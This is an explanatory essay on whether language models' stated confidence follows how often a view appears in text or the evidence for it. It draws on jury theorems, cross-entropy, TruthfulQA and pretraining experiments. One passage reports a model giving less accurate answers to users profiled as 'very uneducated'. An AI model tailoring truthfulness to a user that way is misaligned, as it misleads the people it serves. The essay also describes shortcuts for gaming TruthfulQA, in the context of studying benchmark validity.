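# Whether language models' confidence follows the popularity of a view or the evidence for it

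## Popularity, evidence and confidence: the basic ideas

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous collections of text and produce new text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these assistants all kinds of questions, including some that experts have never settled. An assistant can usually state a degree of certainty with its answer. For example, if a user asks whether a single poet composed both the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, the assistant might reply "probably, about 80%".

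The 80% could reflect how often the one-poet view appears in text, or how strong the evidence for it is. Schoolbooks, quizzes and film reviews call Homer the author of both poems, nearly always in passing, so this view appears in ordinary text far more often than its rival. The evidence includes the metre and stock phrases that the poems share, but also the differences in vocabulary and outlook that have led some scholars since antiquity to propose a second poet. The user presumably wants to know how strong the evidence is, and a count of casual mentions is useful only to the extent that it tracks the evidence, which it sometimes does.

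### Terms

The 80% is the model's *stated confidence*, meaning the probability, or the wording of certainty, that a model gives for a claim when someone asks. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the ways of measuring a model's confidence into three groups, using the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* as an example. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage. They can also ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers, so that 95 replies of "David Fincher" mean a confidence of about 95%. Or they can present the claim with the words "True or False?" and read off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. Only the first method measures stated confidence, and the three measures can disagree, partly because the probability of a word is not the probability of a claim.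 Keeling and Street think it is an open question whether models have degrees of belief at all, but stated confidence needs explaining either way.

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the claims it assigns 70% confidence should be true. Checking this requires a list of claims already known to be true or false.

*Corpus frequency* is how often a claim, or a name tied to it, appears in a model's training text (the "corpus"). *Corpus consensus* is the view that most of the training text on a question asserts or assumes. For example, a travel article that mentions "Homer's *Odyssey*" assumes that Homer wrote the poem, so it counts toward the consensus even though it doesn't argue for that view.

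*Evidential support* is how far the observations, experiments and arguments bearing on a claim favour it over its rivals, with copies of the same evidence counted once. Philosophers often define this in terms of probability. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) applies a version of this to language models, in which evidence confirms a claim if and only if the claim is more probable with the evidence than without it. Stronger evidence raises the probability further, and irrelevant evidence leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that are now well out of date, against these definitions. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 85% with no supporting passage. It rose to 94%, as it should, when the prompt contained a passage that supported the correct answer. But it fell to 71% when the passage concerned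 some other question, although irrelevant evidence should have left it unchanged.

A *contested question* is one on which informed people disagree and for which there is no agreed answer to score against. The Homeric question, whether one poet or more than one composed the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, is contested even though it may well have a true answer.

### From training text to a stated number

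Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. It repeats this over a vast amount of internet text until, as Keeling and Street describe it, the model's probabilities come close to those of the text itself. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or well argued. A sentence that occurs a thousand times produces about a thousand adjustments, unless the developers have removed the duplicates. But predicting text well takes more than memorizing common phrases, because much of the text consists of arguments, and a model that can follow an argument will predict its conclusion better.

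*Post-training* covers the later stages of training, which shape the model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. They can also train it directly to attach calibrated percentages to its claims. So besides the count and the case, the 80% could come from a habit of hedging that the model acquired in post-training, which may have little to do with Homer.

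### When many voices are evidence

A view's popularity is a reason to hold it, and sometimes a very strong one, when many people have looked into the matter separately and most of them have reached that view.

The classic statement is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. Then a larger group is more often right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a group of 11 gets a correct majority about 75% of the time, and a group of 101 about 98% of the time. The votes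 behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, and with more tosses the favoured side is more likely to come up more than half the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a group of 101 gets a wrong majority about 98% of the time.

An actual count can be equally strong evidence. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, reports an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which 50 people, each right 60% of the time, split 30 to 20. The larger side then has a more than 98% chance of being right. Each vote favours its answer by odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The 20 votes on the smaller side cancel 20 on the larger, and the remaining ten give combined odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

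The majority's advantage depends on voters judging independently, and it shrinks quickly when they copy one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classical model in which one voter is an opinion leader and each of the others copies the leader with some probability. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time when thinking alone, and nobody copies, the majority is right 98% of the time. If the other hundred always copy the leader, the majority is right only as often as the leader, 60% of the time. If each copies half the time, the figure is still about 60%, because when the leader is wrong, so many voters copy the mistake that correct votes almost never form a majority. Even if each copies one time in five, the majority is right only about 72% of the time.

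Voters who never speak to one another can still be dependent. They may have heard the same witness or learned the same method, and if the witness lied, they will tend to make the same mistake. Some later versions of the theorem allow for such common causes. In one, the majority still becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, but only up to roughly the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth. Many thousands of texts may credit Homer with both poems, but if they all take the attribution from one ancient tradition, their number cannot make it more reliable than that tradition.

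### Five studies and a hundred texts

Odds make the difference between evidence and repetition easy to see. A study favours a claim 3 to 1 if its result is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. Someone who starts with even odds and learns of one such study should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. If there are five such studies and they are independent, their odds multiply, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, which is 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

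Now suppose that only one study exists and a hundred texts, such as news stories, blog posts and a textbook paragraph, repeat its result. The odds are still 3 to 1. A reader who multiplied by three for every text would get odds with 48 digits from a single study. Suppose also that another claim has five studies, each reported in one text. The first claim appears in twenty times as many texts, but the evidence for the second is 81 times as strong.

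The hundred texts add nothing only if the reader already knows what the study found. Otherwise, repetition can help establish what it found, though it can't make the study more reliable. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which the listener is unsure what the original source said. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each predict a thunderstorm, which the listener initially thinks is 50% likely. Alex's report raises that to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if Jessie relied on a separate forecast, or to 76% if both friends are passing on the same one. Hearing the same forecast twice still helps because friends sometimes garble what they heard, so two matching accounts make it more certain what the forecast was. But the forecast is right only 80% of the time, so the listener's confidence can't exceed 80% however many friends repeat it. A third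 friend with a third separate forecast would take it past 90%.

Most real collections of text lie somewhere between a hundred copies and a hundred separate inquiries. A common approximation treats all the sources as equally correlated and asks how many independent ones they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The formula comes from the variance, a measure of scatter, of an average. The average of n independent measurements has variance v/n, where v is the variance of a single measurement. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance. With r = 0 all the sources count in full, and with r = 1 they count as one. With r = 0.2, ten sources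 count as about 3.6, a hundred as 4.8 and a thousand as about 5. Adding more sources cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 5 in this case.

The formula is a rough guide. Real texts do not share a single r, and dependence can take forms that no set of pairwise correlations captures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The formula also describes the scatter of an average, which is related to, but different from, the odds in the five-studies example. And r has to describe errors, because agreement alone is weak evidence of dependence. Two people who each get five answers in six right will agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met, because both are usually correct.

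### Should more believers move a layperson?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks what a layperson should do when two experts disagree and the layperson cannot judge their arguments. He gives two cases against counting the other experts on each side. In one, a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, a listener hears a rumour from one person and then from three more, all of whom accepted it uncritically. Neither the extra followers nor the extra gossips seem to add any evidence.

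Goldman then proves the point with probabilities. Let H be the claim, and write X and Y for the facts that the first and the second expert believe it. The weight of their agreement splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The factor in the first brackets is the weight of the first expert's opinion alone. The second factor compares how likely the second expert is to agree with the first when H is true and when H is false. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the factor equals 1 and the second opinion changes nothing. The factor is also 1 for someone who goes along with the first expert only 40% of the time, whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For the second opinion to count, the second expert must be at least somewhat more likely to agree when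 H is true than when it is false. This is the *independence condition*, and it requires only partial independence.

The problem can arise even when the believers have had no contact with each other. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One other person uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and reaches the opposite verdict. An onlooker should consider the two verdicts equally likely. Even if the millions discovered their method separately, anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted all the rest, so together their verdicts count as only one.

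The replies to Goldman mostly concern how often real people resemble the followers in these cases. Goldman accepts that scientists who criticise one another's work will often be partly independent, and that larger numbers then deserve more weight. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even a person who relies entirely on someone else's opinion can add support to it, by checking it or by checking that its source is trustworthy. Barnett disagrees with Lackey about the general principle but accepts this point, and explains it with an example of two students in a logic exam. Suppose Beth gets five answers in six right, so the odds that a given answer of hers is correct are 5 to 1. Chad copies her, but checks the solution first and catches half of her mistakes. He always agrees with her when she is right and only half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%.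 If he had worked the problem alone, with Beth's reliability, and reached the same answer, the odds would be 25 to 1, or 96%.

David Coady goes further in *When experts disagree* (2006). He agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but holds that the non-independence principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound if the two probabilities of agreement are equal. But an opponent can fairly question whether they are equal for actual followers, who usually had some choice about whom to follow. Lackey's vetted source is one case where they might differ.

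Some calculations support giving weight to how many people hold a view. Jaksland calculated a lower limit on how often a majority of dependent voters is right, assuming the worst possible pattern of dependence. The majority is still right more often than its average member if the dependence is moderate and the members are fairly competent. But Jaksland also cites Carey and Matheson, who stress that with enough dependence a group can do worse than one of its members alone. Nobody has measured how dependent philosophers' opinions are, and Jaksland does not claim to have settled the matter.

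Someone weighing a large body of text therefore needs to know how each text came to take its side. A classicist who has compared the language of the two epics is at least partly independent of other classicists. A journalist who looked Homer up in an encyclopaedia is like Chad, except that the journalist checked nothing. Readers can seldom trace this in practice, and Pilditch and colleagues show that the difficulty is not only practical. If Alex and Jessie both talk to Danny, and the listener hears only from Danny, the right response depends on whether Alex and Jessie shared a forecast and on how well Danny allowed for that. The standard Bayesian method cannot determine the right response, because it requires the listener to specify how much Danny's word is worth. Readers of a survey article that reports what "most scholars think" are in much the same position.

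### Where popularity and evidence come apart

Following popularity is an error only where popularity and evidence diverge, and on a great many questions they agree. Nearly every text that names the capital of France names Paris, so a model that relied on frequency alone would be correct. Its confidence would also be justified, because many people have had occasion to check the answer and a wrong one would soon have been corrected.

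The error appears when a view is popular for reasons other than the evidence for it, such as many writers copying one source or the view making a better story. A model can then produce an imitative falsehood, a false answer that it gives because the answer is likely given the text it learned from. Asking several models does not reliably fix this, since models that learned from overlapping text can make the same mistakes. Homer is a harder case than either Paris or an outright myth. Most of the texts that credit one poet with both epics are non-discriminating reflectors, meaning they would read the same whoever composed the poems. The one-poet view may still be true, but those texts should barely change a model's confidence in it, and a well-founded 80% would have to rest on other evidence.

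A good calibration score does not show whether a model's confidence follows the popularity of a view or the evidence for it. Suppose that on each of a thousand questions, 80% of the texts favour one answer, and that this answer is correct for 800 of the questions. A model that reports the share of texts as its confidence will give 80% every time and be perfectly calibrated. A model that weighs the evidence can also be perfectly calibrated on the same questions. Keeling and Street quote a related warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

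On a contested question where most of the texts copy one another, the first model, which counts texts, still answers 80%, while the second might answer 40%. There is no answer key to mark them by. The first model's record on settled questions carries over only if popularity matches truth as closely on contested questions, and that is in doubt. If an examiner used majority opinion as the key, the first model would pass whether or not the majority was right.

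## How learning from text makes common falsehoods likely

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If most of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts those texts well will assign that answer a high probability.

### Why next-word prediction reproduces frequencies

Suppose a hundred training texts ask, in the same words, whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. Seventy answer "yes" and thirty answer "no". The proportions are invented, and the correct answer is no.

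Each time the model predicts a word, the training procedure computes the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −log q(next word | preceding text)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gave that word 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. If q is the probability of "yes", the average loss over the hundred texts is

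L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. The loss reaches its minimum there, at 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. A model that had weighed the medical studies and gave "yes" a probability of only 10% would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 1.64, more than twice that of a model that gave "yes" 50%.

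The same holds for any number of possible next words. Let p be the frequencies with which the words follow a given context in the data, and q the model's probabilities. The average loss is then

L = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how varied the data are, and the model can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities, q, are from the conditional frequencies in the data, p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the two match.

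The individual adjustments give the same result. In the usual design, each text that says "yes" raises the model's score for "yes" in proportion to 1 − q, and each text that says "no" lowers it in proportion to q. If seventy texts say "yes" and thirty say "no", the adjustments balance at q = 0.7, because 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7 both equal 21. The balance is the same whether the seventy texts are clinical trials or copies of one remark.

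A real model only approximates this minimum. Few long passages occur twice, so the model has to estimate what comes next from similar ones. It also can't store everything, which can favour a correct claim over an equally common false one. The 70% is the probability of the word "yes", not a confidence the model states. The answer a user sees depends on how the software picks words. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, it produces "yes" seven times in ten, but if it always takes the most probable word, it produces "yes" every time.

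### What context changes

The frequencies in the formula are conditional on the preceding text. Suppose that 80 of the hundred texts are gossip pages, 68 of which say "yes", and 20 are medical journal articles, 2 of which say "yes". The total is still 70, but the best prediction for the probability of "yes" is now 85% after the opening of a gossip page and 10% after the opening of a journal article. A model that can distinguish the two has an average loss of 0.40 instead of 0.61, so training favours sensitivity to vocabulary, layout and tone.

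A pretrained model can therefore give opposite answers to the same question, depending on the text that comes before it. When the question is given without any other text, the model's answer reflects a mixture of the kinds of text in which such a question might appear.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. The paper contrasted these with ordinary failures of learning. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a closer fit to the training text should help. But a closer fit should make imitative falsehoods more common, so larger models, which fit the text better, should give more of them.

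To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380, which they didn't try on the model. Each question came with true and false reference answers and a source, often Wikipedia. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They scored separately whether an answer was informative.

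One person, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250. The best model gave true answers to 58%. These figures describe models from 2021 and earlier, but the pattern across sizes is still instructive. With a standard prompt, the four sizes of GPT-3, measured in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), gave these results:

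| Parameters | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

Larger models were less truthful, as the hypothesis predicted, but only because they gave fewer true answers that were uninformative. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall. A multiple-choice version gives clearer support for the hypothesis because a model can't do well by being vague. It compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the true and false reference answers, and larger models again did worse.

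The result might still have been an artefact of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They had selected more than half of them because the largest GPT-3 model answered them wrongly, and odd wording can cause wrong answers just as popular myths can. Three checks count against this explanation. First, GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that played no part in the selection, also got worse with size. Second, the largest models still did worse than smaller ones when the researchers paraphrased the questions. GPT-3, for example, said that goldfish have a three-second memory under either wording. Third, the researchers changed one to three words in questions so that they no longer touched on a misconception, and larger models in every family did better on these control questions. For example, GPT-3 said incorrectly that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate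 chip cookies originated in the United States.

The checks make it unlikely that grammar or style explains most of the errors, though Lin and colleagues accept that the checks are weaker at ruling out faults connected with a question's meaning. They also inferred that the false answers were likely given the training text, without counting how often those answers occur in it. Some of the answers come from stories that people know are fiction. For example, GPT-3 said that a monkey's paw grants wishes, which is as much a case of answering in the wrong context as of repeating a popular error.

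Changing the context did change the scores. The best model, which scored 58%, was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt about a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment when unsure. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the same model scored 12.5%. But the professor prompt raised the share of true and informative answers only from 18% to 21%, so most of its benefit came from declining to answer. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which a model answered TruthfulQA questions less accurately for users whose profiles called them "very uneducated".

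### How later models changed the picture

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, noted that the decline with size appeared consistently across the older model families. But larger versions of Gopher, OpenAI's InstructGPT and an early Anthropic model did better than smaller ones. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for quality, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as though a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without this added training, the Anthropic model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

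Progress was slow at first. Lin and colleagues extended the InstructGPT trend in a straight line and found that a model with 10^20 parameters, over half a billion times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version. They expected real progress to be faster, and it was. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by TruthfulQA's creators in January 2025, describes the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as probably close to human performance. It also reports that scores now seemed to rise with size even in models without post-training. Those models still scored well below post-trained ones of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training contributed a good deal.

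By then TruthfulQA scores had come to track general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored each model's capability on twelve other tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Among post-trained models, the rank correlation between this score and multiple-choice TruthfulQA was 0.81, and the correlation with the amount of computation used in training was 0.83. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams. Among models with no post-training the figure was 0.70, so the pattern isn't only due to developers training capable models to be truthful. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* partly defends the benchmark by arguing that if every developer had succeeded in making its models try to answer truthfully, the remaining differences would reflect how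 much each model knows.

High scores on the multiple-choice versions are also hard to interpret, because the options themselves can reveal which answers are wrong. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple tricks of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version offering one true and one false answer. They doubted that models had been exploiting the tricks, since nearly all models scored higher with two options than with several. This is weak evidence, because guessing also succeeds more often with two options.

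The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained on the answer options alone picked the true one 83% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports 69% accuracy using only six surface features, such as length and hedging. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

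TruthfulQA has other faults. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve benchmarks, found 47% of it online and reports that such exposure tends to inflate accuracy scores. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that any particular model uses it. Faults in the answer options also can't explain the 2021 results on questions that models answered in their own words. But even a high score earned without shortcuts wouldn't establish that a model follows the evidence, because most of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are famous, and reference works list and correct them. A model would do well without assessing a single study if it gave encyclopaedias more weight than gossip pages, or if it had learned to reject anything resembling folklore.

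### Answers as votes among documents

Owain Evans, one of TruthfulQA's creators, has proposed an account of how models reach their answers that fits this possibility. He wrote it when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, and called parts of it speculative. In his account, how a model reaches an answer depends on whether it reasons in writing first.

When a model answers at once, Evans suspects, it has usually not weighed the evidence. It gives the answer that people gave in documents relevant to the question, with more influence for documents resembling the sources that led to truthful answers during post-training. In a simplified version, which he credits to Andrew Trask, the model has memorized its training documents and holds a vote among them. Written as a formula, the probability of an answer A is

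P(A) = total weight of the documents that say A / total weight of all the documents that answer

where a document's weight combines its relevance and its apparent reliability. In the knuckle-cracking example, suppose that post-training makes a journal article count ten times as much as a gossip page. The documents that say "yes" then have a weight of 68 + 2 × 10 = 88, and those that say "no" have 12 + 18 × 10 = 192. The probability of "yes" drops from 70% to 31%, although the model has learned nothing new about knuckles. The vote also makes no allowance for copying. If eighteen journal articles all rest on the same trial, they still count as eighteen.

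When a model reasons before answering, its written steps are more likely to determine the answer. Evans adds that models sometimes reach an answer that doesn't follow from their stated reasoning, and that the gain from reasoning first was modest for many tasks. A model that has already answered can often produce a proof or cite experiments on request, but that justification did not cause the answer. Evans compares this to the many people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem without having gone through the proof.

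He names three ways in which a model might evaluate a claim without written reasoning, any of which would make the voting account incomplete:

- It might have something like an expert's trained intuition. Evans doubts that this would be reliable, because in some fields even the best human experts need careful observation, experiments or proofs.
- It might reason internally while producing the answer. Asked whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell, a model can combine two facts that no document has compared, although GPT-4 struggled when the birth years were close.
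- It might have drawn the conclusion during training, while compressing related facts into a compact form. Evans considers this unlikely for complex scientific questions, since models that learned "A is B" did not automatically infer "B is A".

Evans concludes that models don't work purely by voting, because they can solve, without writing out any steps, elementary mathematics problems that weren't in their training data.

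Some critics say that language models parrot their training text. Evans replies that a model, unlike a parrot repeating one speaker, combines many speakers, and that combined judgments, such as averaged forecasts or market prices, often beat most of the individuals who contribute to them. He adds that a model may understand what a claim means even when it hasn't checked whether the claim is true. This is a good reply, but it is subject to the same conditions as Condorcet's theorem. Evans accepts that methods of combining judgments usually fail when everyone shares a strong bias. They also work less well when the documents copy one another.

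### What sounds true and what is true

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to how plausible a claim seems or to whether it is true. They used the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo3, a family of openly documented models. OLMo3's developers published *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining, so the researchers could follow a single model as it learned.

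The researchers first showed the model labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The labels fit equally well whether the rule is to judge if a claim is true or if it sounds true. The test claims, for which these two rules give different answers, were 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False".

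Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, so pretraining did not steadily teach the models to tell truth from plausibility. The same happened in Apertus, another open model family. Wen and colleagues give no figures in the text for the size of these swings, but they do for a related test. In it, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3, and the next sum breaks the pattern. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% on this test after training on 2.17 trillion words and word fragments, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

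Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so the swings were not general noise. They also appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues think that shallow patterns learned early compete with more general ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind wins. In a small experiment on the sums, they could push the model toward either kind by choosing the text it was trained on next.

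The study gives mixed evidence on whether larger models will simply outgrow imitative falsehoods. Wen and colleagues found that larger models followed the more general rule more often, and they say their results do not refute the claim that scale helps. But on harder tasks, larger models still fell back from that rule after training on trillions of words, and among models trained with equal amounts of computation, the larger ones had no advantage. A developer who relied on scale alone could therefore stop training when the model happened to favour what sounds true, and neither the training loss nor the usual benchmarks would reveal it.

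The truthiness test used pretrained models that had just been shown examples that fit the wrong rule, so it does not show how often a finished assistant makes this mistake. How true a claim sounds is also different from how common it is in text. Wen and colleagues chose claims that seem surprising, but a surprising fact about Mercury may appear often in quiz books.

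## When training favours the correct claim and when it does not

A model might give a correct answer a higher probability than an equally common wrong one, because one correct rule that solves thousands of problems takes up less of the model's limited storage than thousands of unrelated mistakes. A model that only matched frequencies would give both answers the same probability.

### Correct answers against equally common errors

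Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each presented once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the training data, each incorrect solution contained a random error. In the other, the errors were coherent, meaning that all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac.

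Researchers usually check which solution a model favours by comparing the probability of the correct one with that of a single incorrect one. When errors are random, this comparison makes the model's preference for the correct solution look stronger than it is. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions and the model hasn't memorised which of them appeared in training. If half the training solutions are correct and the model only matches frequencies, it gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable.

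Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, and added up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. The two measures gave very different results:

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution wins the pairwise comparison | Random errors: summed share | Coherent errors: summed share |
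|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than frequency alone would give them. With a second, differently built set of problems, the figure at the same model size was 59.4%. Small models also spread probability over wrong solutions that they never saw, so the smaller models' scores below 50% don't show a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7% and the smallest only 64.1%.

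Correct solutions had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The first version of the paper drew stronger conclusions from pairwise scores. In one experiment, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79% when each type of problem had two false rules instead of one, but the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov withdrew the argument based on that rise, as well as the claim that models favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes more information to describe. Despite the paper's title, Krestnikov now calls compression "motivation, not a measured mechanism".

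### Errors that a model can predict

The results fit a simpler explanation, that a model gives a false answer less probability when it can't predict that answer from the problem. In a further experiment, Krestnikov always scored the correct answer against the same set of possible wrong answers, and changed only how the wrong answers in the training texts were chosen from that set. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 54.9% of the probability. When the choice depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, a pattern the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell to 43.4%. The same contrast appeared in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

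That drop is hard to interpret. Compared only with the wrong answer that the texts used, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability. The lower share could also mean that the model was less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved data can't separate the two explanations.

Krestnikov also trained models on texts in which errors outnumbered correct solutions. With two random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct solution 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 44.9%. With four errors, the figures were 20% and 36.1%. So the correct answer kept an advantage even in the minority, though the errors were not concentrated on a single wrong answer.

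With coherent errors, by contrast, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise score is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution over this rule 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result. So it isn't established that every consistent error escapes correction.

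These results come from one author working with very small models. The largest GPT-3 had more than fifty times as many parameters as the biggest of them. Nearly all the texts were mathematics, though Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with consistent substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out this consistent falsehood either.

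### Clues about which texts to trust

Krestnikov's problems contained no clues about who had written a solution. Ordinary text contains many such clues, and a model that picks up on them could favour a claim for reasons other than how often it appears.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. If a page has called the moon landing a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow. A model that keeps track of whether a page is reliable will therefore predict the rest of it better, even though nobody has labelled anything true or false.

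They calculated the benefit for an artificial language in which each text contains two facts. In a fraction ρ of the texts both facts are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart from the first fact lowers its loss on the second by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

provided that there are very many possible random answers. With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 if half the texts are correct but only 0.056 if 99% are. Small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on such texts memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. They began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500, even though 99% of the texts were correct.

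A test on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, was consistent with the hypothesis. The model completed simple facts about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used labels for about 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 articles. Of these mentions, 2.09% were labelled "certain-false". If such mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have this label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

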